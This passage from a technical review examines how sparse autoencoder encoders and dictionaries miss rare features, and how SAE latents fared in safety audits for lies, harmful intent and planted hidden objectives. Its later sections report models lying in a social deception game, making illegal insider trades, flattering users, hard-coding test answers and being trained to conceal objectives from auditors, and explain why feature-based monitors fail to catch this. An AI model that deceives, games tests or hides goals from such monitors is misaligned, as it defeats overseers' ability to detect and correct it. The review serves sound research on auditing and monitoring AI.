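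In all these experiments, the dictionary was trained with the greedy encoder, so poor results for MP-SAE do not show that greedy inference would fail on a better dictionary. In the synthetic tests of Choi and colleagues with 6,144 equally common features, the learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true directions, and the greedy codes were almost perfect. With 9,216 features, the similarity fell to 0.17 and the codes failed too. This suggests that learning the dictionary was the main problem in these tests.

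### Building a dictionary from sampled activations

A greedy method can also build a dictionary without gradient training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) uses activations from the language model as atoms. ITDA takes each activation in a sample in turn and reconstructs it by matching pursuit with the atoms collected so far. If the squared error exceeds a chosen threshold, ITDA scales the activation to length one and adds it to the dictionary. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary. Unlike MP-SAE, ITDA allows negative coefficients.

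Leask and colleagues trained ITDA on about a million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions for the SAEs, and in about 1% of the training time. This let them build dictionaries for the 70B and 405B Llama 3.1 models on a consumer GPU. On Pythia models, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. Leask and colleagues recommend it mainly where training SAEs would cost too much.

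Each ITDA atom comes with the text and token that produced it. These give an analyst a starting point for interpreting the atom, but they can be misleading. One atom in the 70-billion-parameter model came from the word "a" but responded most strongly to offers to help students with homework. An activation normally contains several features, so an ITDA atom is likely to be a mixture of them.

The error threshold also limits which rare features ITDA can add. If the dictionary already reconstructs everything else in an activation, a new feature perpendicular to the existing atoms adds the square of its strength to the error. ITDA then stores a new atom only if the feature's strength exceeds the square root of the threshold. It adds no atom for a weaker feature, however often that feature appears.

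## Which encoders find rare features?

An audit can miss a rare feature because training produced no atom for it, because its atom points in the wrong direction, or because the encoder leaves the latent inactive even though the atom is right. A better encoder can help only with the third problem. To fix the first two, the analyst has to change the training data or method.

Even very large dictionaries lack atoms for many concepts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites a test on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites a rough estimate from the same research that reliably capturing a concept occurring once in a billion tokens may take an SAE with a billion latents.

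### Training on average error favours common features

Suppose a feature fires with probability p and strength c, and its direction is perpendicular to all the others. Leaving it out of the dictionary adds c² to the squared error whenever it is present, or pc² on average. Omitting a weak feature with p = 0.01 and c = 1 therefore adds 0.01 to the average error. Omitting a feature five times as strong that fires once in 100,000 activations adds 0.00025, which is 40 times less. If the SAE has room for only one more latent, training uses it for the common weak feature.

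A sparsity penalty doesn't add to this bias by itself. If the penalty is λ per active latent, a latent for the feature changes the average loss by −p(c² − λ), which is an improvement whenever c² is greater than λ, however small p is. With enough latents and unlimited training, rarity alone would not exclude a feature. But real SAEs have too few latents, and training may stop before it achieves such a small improvement.

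*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested the effect of feature frequency with 3,200 features and as many latents. In one test, where every feature fired with the same probability, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. Only three features had a BatchTopK atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The paper suggests that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of latents active for each input leaves less room for alternative codes.

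In the other setting, the probabilities ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

The pc² rule accounts for much of this pattern. With these probabilities, the most common 9% of features make up about 59% of feature occurrences, and the rarest half make up less than 1%. Strength did not depend on frequency, so the same shares apply to average squared strength. An SAE could therefore miss the rarest half of the features and lose less than 1% of what it has to reconstruct. But rarity can't explain why three of the SAEs also failed when all features were equally common.

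### Few examples make a poor atom

A rare feature can have its own latent and still get an atom that poorly matches the feature's direction. Suppose the latent fires on exactly the n training activations that contain the feature, always at the same strength. The atom that minimises squared error points along the average of those activations. If the rest of each activation is unrelated and five times as long as the feature's contribution, the atom's expected cosine similarity with the true direction is about 1/√(1 + 25/n). This gives 0.53 for 10 examples, 0.89 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000.

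More examples don't help if the same context always comes with the feature, because the context never averages out. For instance, if every example of deception in the training text comes from fiction, the atom may represent deceptive fiction and so respond less strongly to deception in an ordinary email. This is the same mixing as in feature hedging.

### Rare features also learn slowly

Gradient training moves an atom only when its latent is active, so rare features learn slowly. Vafaii and colleagues make this precise for BeFOND, their sparse coding model without an encoder. They fix the inferred codes for one training batch and let D* be the dictionary that minimises the loss for those codes. Under ordinary gradient training with learning rate η, the dictionary follows

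dD/dt = −η(D − D*)E.

The matrix E records how often latents are active, alone and together, and its diagonal contains each latent's firing rate. If latents never fired together, the error in each atom would shrink at a rate proportional to how often its latent fires. In general, the ratio of the slowest direction's convergence time to the fastest's is at least the ratio of the highest firing rate to the lowest. For firing probabilities from 0.0005 to 0.4, the slowest direction takes at least 800 times as long as the fastest.

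A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution, instead of by how far the weights move. Changing a rarely used atom hardly affects that distribution, so the method allows it a larger step. Mathematically, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix like E that the model computes from its prior beliefs. If the two matrices match, E cancels:

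dD/dt = −η(D − D*).

Every atom then approaches its target at the same rate, however rare its feature is. The theorem covers one update with fixed codes and matching matrices, conditions that real training meets only approximately. It also applies only to the speed of learning. A natural gradient can increase how much the dictionary learns from each occurrence of a feature, but it can't add occurrences missing from the training data.

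Most SAEs train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. In a simplified analysis with known codes, Vafaii and colleagues show that Adam can still leave a gap of at least the square root of the frequency ratio, or about 28 for a ratio of 800.

BeFOND treats each latent as on or off and estimates the probability that it is on. The estimate starts from a learned prior, so a rare latent needs more evidence to switch on. At the standard setting, a latent with a prior of 1 in 100 needs evidence that adds 4.6 to its log-odds to pass 50% in the first step, and one with a prior of 1 in 100,000 needs 11.5. Each step's estimate becomes the prior for the next, so evidence can build up over several steps.

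### How well BeFOND detects rare features

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. The table gives the average match between learned atoms and true directions, and the F1 scores for detecting all features and for detecting the least frequent quarter. The modified SAEs include changes meant to reactivate inactive latents.

| Method | Match of atoms | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
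|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0 or 1 |
| MP-SAE | 0.81 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field model with Adam | 0.78 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| ReLU | 0.65 | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| Modified Matryoshka | 0.84 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |
| Modified JumpReLU | 0.86 | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |
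| Modified BatchTopK | 0.81 | 0.683 | 0.585 | 504 |

Each of the first seven rows is an average of three training runs, and each of the last three comes from one run. The study did not include a plain TopK SAE, which did best in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

BeFOND leads on every measure, but the modified SAEs are the fairer comparison. Nearly half of the plain JumpReLU SAE's latents were dead. Rescuing dead latents, adjusting the sparsity and lowering the learning rate late in training raised its rare-feature score from 0.187 to 0.729. Much of the difference between BeFOND and the ordinary SAEs therefore came from how the SAEs were trained rather than from the limits of a one-pass encoder.

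Two other comparisons suggest that the learning rule matters. Like BeFOND, the mean-field model infers each code by repeated updates, but it trains its dictionary with Adam. It scored 0.726 on rare features, while BeFOND scored 0.952. BeFOND, which uses natural gradients for both inference and learning, also achieved better recovery with fewer updates than two separately tuned variants, one that used ordinary gradients only for learning and one that used them for both.

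MP-SAE did much better here than in the earlier SynthSAEBench tests, where it had only 4,096 latents. When a greedy encoder has an atom available for every feature, it has fewer missing features to approximate with the wrong atoms. Detection also depends on more than the dictionary, since MP-SAE scored 0.824 on rare features and the modified BatchTopK SAE scored 0.585, even though their average match with the true directions was almost the same. Part of BatchTopK's shortfall is therefore probably due to latents failing to fire, although its atoms for rare features could also be worse than its average. Choi and colleagues found that MP-SAE collapsed on other synthetic data with a wide range of frequencies, so its success here may not carry over.

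Even the rarest features in this benchmark fire about once in 2,000 activations, so each appeared roughly 100,000 times in training. The results do not show how any of these methods would handle a feature with 50 examples.

### BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B, and its cost

BeFOND's advantage was smaller on real activations. Classifiers that used one of BeFOND's about 524,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 tasks. Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same 50 million tokens reached 77.4% and 77.3%. With five latents per classifier, BeFOND reached 81.7% and BatchTopK 81.4%.

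BeFOND had a clearer lead on RAVEL, where it scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748. RAVEL edits one attribute in the model's representation and checks that the other attributes stay the same. Neither test measures how well an encoder detects rare features.

These tests are also weak evidence of whether the latents match true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding their atoms or encoder directions at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, while fully trained ones scored 0.72 on both. BeFOND's lead is much larger than these differences on RAVEL, but not on probing.

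Training BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long per token as training BatchTopK. With 524,288 latents on eight H200 processors, BeFOND took 989 seconds to train on a million tokens and BatchTopK took 70. BeFOND also repeats its inference for every activation it analyses. Vafaii and colleagues used ten inference steps on Gemma and 200 on the synthetic data.

### Training on narrower text

Another remedy is to make the feature more common in the training data. If a feature fires once in 100,000 activations overall but appears only in a domain that makes up 0.1% of the text, it fires once in 100 activations within that domain. At strength 5, capturing the feature lowers the average loss by 0.25 within that domain, compared with 0.00025 across all the text.

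Muhamed and colleagues start with a small set of examples, retrieve similar text from a large corpus, and continue training a general SAE on that text. In one test, they expanded 9,200 tokens of physics text to 13.9 million. The specialised SAE's latents promoted many more of the rare physics words in the model's output than the latents of an SAE trained further on the whole corpus. This shows that the specialised SAE had more latents related to rare concepts, but not that those latents fire whenever the concepts are present.

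They also tried a loss that puts more weight on the worst-reconstructed activations. For losses L₁ to L_N in a batch, the tilted loss is

(1/t) log[(e^{tL₁} + … + e^{tL_N})/N].

Suppose 99 activations each have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 5. Ordinary averaging gives that last activation 1% of the weight in the gradient, but the tilted loss with t = 1 gives it 58%. If its loss is high because the dictionary lacks a rare feature, the extra weight pushes the dictionary to add that feature. But an activation that is merely unusual or noisy gets the same extra weight. Muhamed and colleagues describe the result as better coverage of rare concepts in exchange for less precise control.

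A separate test without the tilted loss used specialised SAEs to remove gender information from a profession classifier. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 12.5%. Five example biographies were enough to retrieve the training text, which is encouraging for an auditor who has a few examples of a dangerous behaviour, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no examples to start from.

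Further training can also damage the features an SAE already has. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the original SAE fixed and trains a small second SAE to predict its reconstruction errors on the new domain. The analyst uses both SAEs together. The table compares methods on Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, with transcripts of United Nations debates as the new domain.

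| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.719 | 0.693 |
| Original SAE plus second SAE | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| Original SAE plus new random latents, training only those | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Further training of the whole SAE | 0.515 | 0.850 |

Training the whole SAE further gave the best reconstruction of the debates but badly damaged its performance on general text. The second SAE avoided that damage with only 1,024 extra latents, about five of them active at a time. Adding new latents to the original SAE worked almost as well. On Russian text, the second SAE raised the variance explained from 0.455 to 0.725.

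An SAE trained only on a narrow domain can also reconstruct that domain better. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance on medical text than general SAEs with the same number of latents, and some of their latents represented specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. None of these three studies started from a list of known rare features and checked how many the SAE recovered, so their evidence that narrow training finds rare features is mostly indirect.

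### How TopK crowds out a weak feature

Even a well-learned atom is useless to an auditor if its latent doesn't fire. TopK keeps only the k highest-scoring latents on each token, so whether a latent fires depends on the scores of the others. Suppose k is 2 and the target latent scores 1.0. If three other latents score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2, TopK keeps the first two and the target doesn't fire. On another token, where the other scores are 0.3 and 0.2, the target would rank first with the same score. In the earlier calculation with 100 features present, TopK detected the weak feature only 1% of the time.

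BatchTopK shares the places across a training batch. If the batch contains the busy token and a quiet one with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, BatchTopK has four places to fill. The four highest scores all belong to the busy token, so the target fires and the quiet token gets no active latents. In a batch of equally busy tokens, the target could lose its place again. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) therefore sets a fixed threshold for each latent after training, so that whether it fires no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

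Developers often use one global threshold instead of a separate threshold for each latent. The common latents largely determine that threshold because they produce most of the scores. A rare feature whose usual score is below it will be missed every time. Separate thresholds can fix this, but only if the calibration data contain enough examples of the feature. Levinson used 5 million tokens, in which a feature with a frequency of one in a million would appear about five times.

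Competition during training can also stop an atom from being learned. A latent that is never selected gets no signal from the reconstruction error and may become dead. To prevent this, the modified BatchTopK SAE that Vafaii and colleagues tested used a rule called MinFire. For most of training, MinFire reserved a place for each latent's highest positive score in the batch, then filled the remaining places as usual.

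TopK's strict limit may therefore help it learn a dictionary but make it worse at detecting features afterwards. This fits a small synthetic test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, in which the TopK dictionary was good but TopK's own encoder caused most of the errors.

### How absorption silences a general latent

Absorption can stop a latent from firing even when few other latents compete with it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces absorption to hierarchies, in which a specific "child" feature appears only when a more general "parent" feature is also present. Suppose the parent and child have perpendicular directions, d₀ and d₁, and both have strength one. The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly.

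| Atoms | Code for the parent alone | Code for parent and child together |
|---|---|---|
| d₀ and d₁ | One active latent, coefficient 1 | Two active latents, coefficients adding up to 2 |
| d₀ and (d₀ + d₁)/√2 | One active latent, coefficient 1 | One active latent, coefficient 1.41 |

The dictionary with the blended atom needs fewer active latents and has a smaller coefficient sum, so training with either kind of sparsity penalty favours it. A one-pass encoder can produce these codes by giving the parent latent the encoder direction d₀ − d₁, which scores 1 on the parent alone and 0 when the child is also present. If the child often appeared without its parent, the blended atom would cause large errors, which would push training towards keeping the two directions separate.

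Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, an SAE with an L1 penalty learned all four perfectly. They then made one feature (the child) appear only when another (the parent) was present. The parent was present in 25% of activations and the child in 5%. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, so it missed a fifth of the parent's occurrences. Its atom still matched the parent's direction perfectly, so an auditor who checked only the atom would see nothing wrong.

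Chanin and colleagues found the same failure in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. A general latent fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The latent for "short" had only about a fifth of the general latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly. Turning it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's atom, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information even though the general latent had not fired.

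An audit could miss a dangerous behaviour in the same way. A latent that seems to detect deception might fire on most examples but not on a particular kind that has its own latent. Auditors would not discover this by reading the texts on which the general latent fires, because those texts don't include the missed cases.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including several hundred public ones and some TopK SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts a case only if the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent affects the output much more than the rest.

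Absorption does not seem to affect rare general features more than common ones. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty to reduce absorption, compared first-letter features for all 26 letters on a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The rare letters Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, and the rate rose slightly with frequency. But even these letters are common compared with many features an auditor might look for.

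The specific feature's frequency also matters, because a specific feature can stop the general latent from firing only if the SAE has a latent for it. The general latent may therefore still fire on special cases too rare to have their own latent. Adding latents to the SAE covers more of these special cases, which can create new inputs where the general latents fail to fire. Consistent with this, Chanin and colleagues measured more absorption in wider SAEs, and also in sparser ones. An auditor who trains a larger SAE to capture rare features may therefore need to monitor the related specific latents as well as the general one.

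## What have sparse features detected in safety work on real models?

Most of the evidence on encoders so far comes from synthetic data or from simple properties such as a word's first letter. Safety researchers have also used SAEs on real language models to look for lies, harmful requests and hidden goals. Several ran other methods on the same task, so we can judge how much the sparse features contributed.

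Some of this work starts from a concept the researchers could name. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE latents with classifiers built on raw activations. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) made the same comparison for detecting requests with harmful intent. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) checked whether latents labelled as deception fire when a model lies. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tried to flag unsafe text without learning from unsafe examples.

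Other researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask an investigator to find it. Anthropic ran such an auditing game with human teams in 2025. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours and used an AI agent as the investigator. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) planted objectives in two models and searched for them using a dictionary trained on other models.

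| Study | Model | Encoder | Task | With sparse features | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | JumpReLU, TopK | 113 text-classification tasks | No average gain | Classifiers on raw activations did better on average |
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | JumpReLU | Detect harmful intent | Nearly perfect on familiar data, worse on new data | A linear probe was nearly perfect on both |
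| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU | Detect lies told to win a game | Most latents labelled as deception stayed silent | No probe for comparison |
| Chen, Kur and colleagues | Six models, 1.5 to 26 billion parameters | ReLU | Flag unsafe text without unsafe examples | Mean AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 on the five larger models | 0.90 for the best method on raw activations, 0.99 for a supervised probe |
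| Anthropic's auditing game | A model trained to conceal its objective | SAE | Find the hidden objective | Three of four teams succeeded, with SAEs among the tools | Searching the training data by meaning also worked well |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire's SAE | Identify one of 14 planted behaviours | Little benefit overall | 35.5% success with chat alone, 58.0% with the best black-box tool |
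| Wu and Che | Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | BatchTopK | Rank latents to find a planted objective | Ranked first in all six runs | Compared only with other sparse dictionaries |

### Linear probes usually win when the concept is known

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated how a practitioner would choose a classifier. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations and a simpler one on 16 or 128 selected SAE latents. They kept whichever did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. The SAE classifier was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

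They had expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor. They tried as few as two training examples, positive examples as rare as 5%, and wrong labels on up to half of the examples. On average, the SAE latents did not improve results under any of these conditions. Even 5% is common compared with what an audit may look for, such as a feature that occurs once in 10,000 activations.

The SAE classifiers' success rate depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. SAE classifiers that used only the last token of each text won on 2.2% of the datasets. Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised the share to 19.6%, but the baseline classifier on raw activations still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues allowed both kinds of classifier to use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that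 a study that favoured SAEs had also compared them with last-token classifiers. They caution that the two studies differed in other ways, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

A latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. This looks much like the silent feature an auditor worries about, but the encoder missed something only if the latent represents the room rather than the English words. The classification score is the same in either case.

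SAE latents did better on a grammar dataset with many wrong labels. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the vote of three language models disagreed with the official label on about a quarter. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text beat both a classifier trained on raw activations and one trained on 128 latents. Both classifiers had learned from the wrong labels, while the SAE was trained without labels.

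Smith and colleagues at DeepMind chose harmful intent because developers already want to detect it. They trained their classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The new prompts included harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless ones that looked harmful. A linear probe on layer 20 was almost perfect even on the new prompts, and no single SAE latent matched it. Classifiers with five or more latents came close but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy than the probe on the new prompts.

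The public SAEs for this model were not trained on the model's own chat replies. Further training on chat conversations noticeably improved the best single latent, so part of the shortfall came from the SAE's training data. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the SAE caused the rest. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe succeeds by combining many other concepts.

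The SAE also helped improve the training data for the linear probe it was compared with. Its latents showed that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. The team removed these differences, which a linear probe might otherwise have learned instead of harmful intent.

At least one report, Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, gives the opposite ranking. It describes a monitor for personal data that was trained on synthetic text and used on real customer text. SAE classifiers handled this shift better than the alternatives, and also did better on non-English text and with wrong labels. Goodfire develops interpretability tools and was reporting on its own work, so the result carries less weight than an independent test. Still, it covers the kind of shift between training and use that monitors face in practice.

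### Latents labelled as deception stayed silent during lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted a party game in which one player wins by hiding a secret role. Each model received an invented game history and then had to answer players who demanded to know its role. All 38 models lied at least once, although the number of trials ranged from 2 to 30 per model.

The researchers then examined examples with Gemma Scope, whose latents have labels written by a language model. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not fire in most of the lies, so a monitor that watched them would have missed most of the deception. Only a latent labelled as secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

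This doesn't prove that the encoder missed a deception feature. A latent that fires on stories about betrayal can be labeled "deception" even if it is unrelated to the model's own lies. The dictionary might also lack an atom for such lies. Or the model might represent a bluff in a game differently from other deception.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to change the behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B by turning latents up and down. Adjusting latents labelled as deception did not stop it from lying, but adjusting a latent for bananas could stop it from mentioning bananas. They suggest that either the labels are wrong or lying depends on a pattern spread over many latents.

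In a second test, the model played a stock trader with inside information. Across 149 prompts, the average activity of the latents differed clearly between replies that made the illegal trade and replies that refused. But the latents that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may have reflected the reply's topic rather than its dishonesty. The comparison also used the same prompts to select the latents and to show the difference, so it did not test how well they would detect new cases.

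Linear probes have a better record than labelled latents at detecting deception, though on a different task. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Neither paper reports a test of both methods on the same lies.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

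In AuditBench, each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, hard-coding the answers to software tests or favouring one country's interests. Further training teaches the model not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one extra tool before it makes ten guesses about the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

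One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The most successful tool used another model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. The SAE helped little on any type of target model.

The design of the SAE tool may explain part of this. It ran the target on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 strongest latents at each token, leaving out positions where the latents had no common theme. The model may not represent a behaviour on generic prompts if it appears only in a narrow context, in which case the behaviour's latent should be inactive. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no tool that used the model's internals helped to find it. Listing only the strongest latents can also leave out a weak one, as TopK does.

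The SAE's best result came on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. If the SAE made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would arise less than 1% of the time for a given model. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case from 56 models, so chance is a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests, but the latents the tool listed did concern AI governance and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask the right questions. Two black-box tools did even better on this model, each succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

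An agent can also fail to use the evidence an SAE provides. In an audit of a model that hard-coded test answers, the SAE listed a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for hard-coding. An encoder that detected more features would not have solved this problem.

In Anthropic's earlier game, three of the four teams of human investigators found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game in favour of interpretability, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. But the better teams had both the tools and the data, so the comparison can't isolate what the SAE added. Marks, one of the game's authors, later listed it among the tasks where a simpler method, searching the training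 data by meaning, had proved a good baseline. Only an auditor who has the training data can use that method.

Wu and Che report the strongest result for sparse features. They train a shared dictionary, called an atlas, on the activations of four models. To audit a fifth, they keep the atlas's codes fixed and fit only a linear decoder from them to the new model's activations. They then subtract this reconstruction and train a second, smaller BatchTopK SAE on what is left. This resembles greedy pursuit, since they remove what common features explain before looking for anything unusual.

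To test it, they planted three objectives in both Mistral and Qwen, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and arguing for Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion. They ranked the latents by how much more strongly each fired on text that expressed the objective than on control text. The latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best relevant latent from a conventionally trained SAE ranked only 12th, and the best from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained jointly on two models, ranked 9th. Suppressing the top directions from the second SAE removed the planted behaviour without affecting the control answers.

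Wu and Che attribute the gain to reduced competition, since shared features no longer take up places in the second SAE. The test was easier than a real audit because the ranking relied on prompts known to trigger the objective, and the second SAE was trained on the resulting text, in which the planted feature was common. The method also misses dangerous tendencies that all the reference models share, because the atlas classifies them as normal.

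Researchers also use SAE features to change safety-related behaviour. But Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* that the features' apparent advantage over ordinary steering on Gemma-2-9B reversed when both methods acted at the same layer.

### SAE features in system cards

Developers now use sparse features in their own safety assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, lists SAE features among the methods the company tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The earlier *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a chapter on the model's internals, much of it about whether the model represents that someone is testing it.

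Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a public summary of that work, lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The investigators used gradients to estimate which latents affected the model's output, and these estimates are stronger evidence than a label alone.

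These assessments show that SAEs are practical on very large models and can suggest what to investigate. The assessments can't provide a miss rate, because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous features in such a model. AuditBench plants known behaviours in its models so that auditors can measure how many they miss.

### Detecting unsafe text without unsafe examples

A supervised probe may miss a kind of harm that was not in its training examples, so Chen, Kur and colleagues train only on safe text. They compute SAE codes for about 200,000 safe examples and group similar codes into clusters. For a new text, the simpler of their two methods finds the nearest cluster, adds up how far each selected latent is from that cluster's average, and flags the text if the total is large.

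On the five larger models, this method had a mean AUROC of 0.904, and a version that learns which latents to use in each cluster had 0.909. A mixture of Gaussians, a standard statistical model, reached 0.903 on the raw activations. The difference from the supervised probe was wider at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, where the probe caught an average of 94% of unsafe texts, compared with 47% and 62% for the two SAE methods and 61% for the mixture.

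The simpler method selects the latents that are most often active on safe text, so its score excludes any latent that activates only on dangerous text. It detects unusual patterns among common features. On the 20-billion-parameter model, discarding the less common latents raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900. The study is good evidence that sparse codes have useful structure, but it provides little evidence about whether an encoder detects rare features.

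The simpler method also flagged unfamiliar harmless text. When Chen, Kur and colleagues added two new types of harmless text, its AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, and on three of the six models it rated harmless texts as more suspicious on average than unsafe ones. Adjusting the score within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe and new harmless texts, brought the AUROC of both SAE methods to between 0.962 and 0.990. The learned version then slightly outperformed the supervised probe on all six models, although it was now using unsafe examples too.

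### Discovery and detection

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these comparisons test how well a method detects known concepts, and that SAEs are better suited to searching for concepts not specified in advance. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* wrote that the negative results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for discovery.

Marks goes further, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at classification. A probe trained on good examples can already find a suitable direction, and restricting it to a few latents may not help it generalise. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers should rely on a few concepts, and a negative result is not evidence that the SAE's latents are wrong.

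Smith and colleagues at DeepMind accept part of this argument. They still recommend SAEs for exploring mysterious behaviour, as they did when they discovered the formatting differences. But they consider it a bad sign that the SAE's latents could not match the useful direction for harmful intent that a linear probe found. An SAE that had separated the model's activations into the right concepts should at least have come close. After this and other negative results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

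Discoveries made with SAEs should also be compared against baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. They then found the same flaw by running an ordinary classifier over other text and looking at where it responded most. AuditBench comes closest to a fair test of discovery, because the agent doesn't know what it is looking for, and there the SAE helped with few behaviours. Defenders of SAEs are right that probing results can't settle whether SAEs are useful for discovery, but there is still little direct evidence that they are.

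Marks sees most of the promise in a third use, between the two, where an auditor knows which concept is a problem but has no data that separate it from everything else. For example, a classifier might guess people's professions partly from their gender, in a dataset where the two always go together. An auditor who can read the latents' labels can switch off the ones for gender without collecting new examples. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well in this case, which makes the example a weaker demonstration than it first seemed.

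Behavioural tests can't fully replace internal evidence. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a property throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it. They want outside evaluators to have access to linear probes, comparisons of the model before and after training, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see what changes. They don't include SAE features in the evidence they propose.

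### No study isolated the encoder

None of the studies in the table changed the encoder while keeping the dictionary fixed. Kantamneni and colleagues came closest when they compared eight types of SAE on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, but each type had learned its own dictionary, as in the sparse coding test on Gemma described earlier. Newer types did slightly better, though the trend was not statistically significant. DeepMind's extra training on chat data could also have changed both the encoder and the dictionary.

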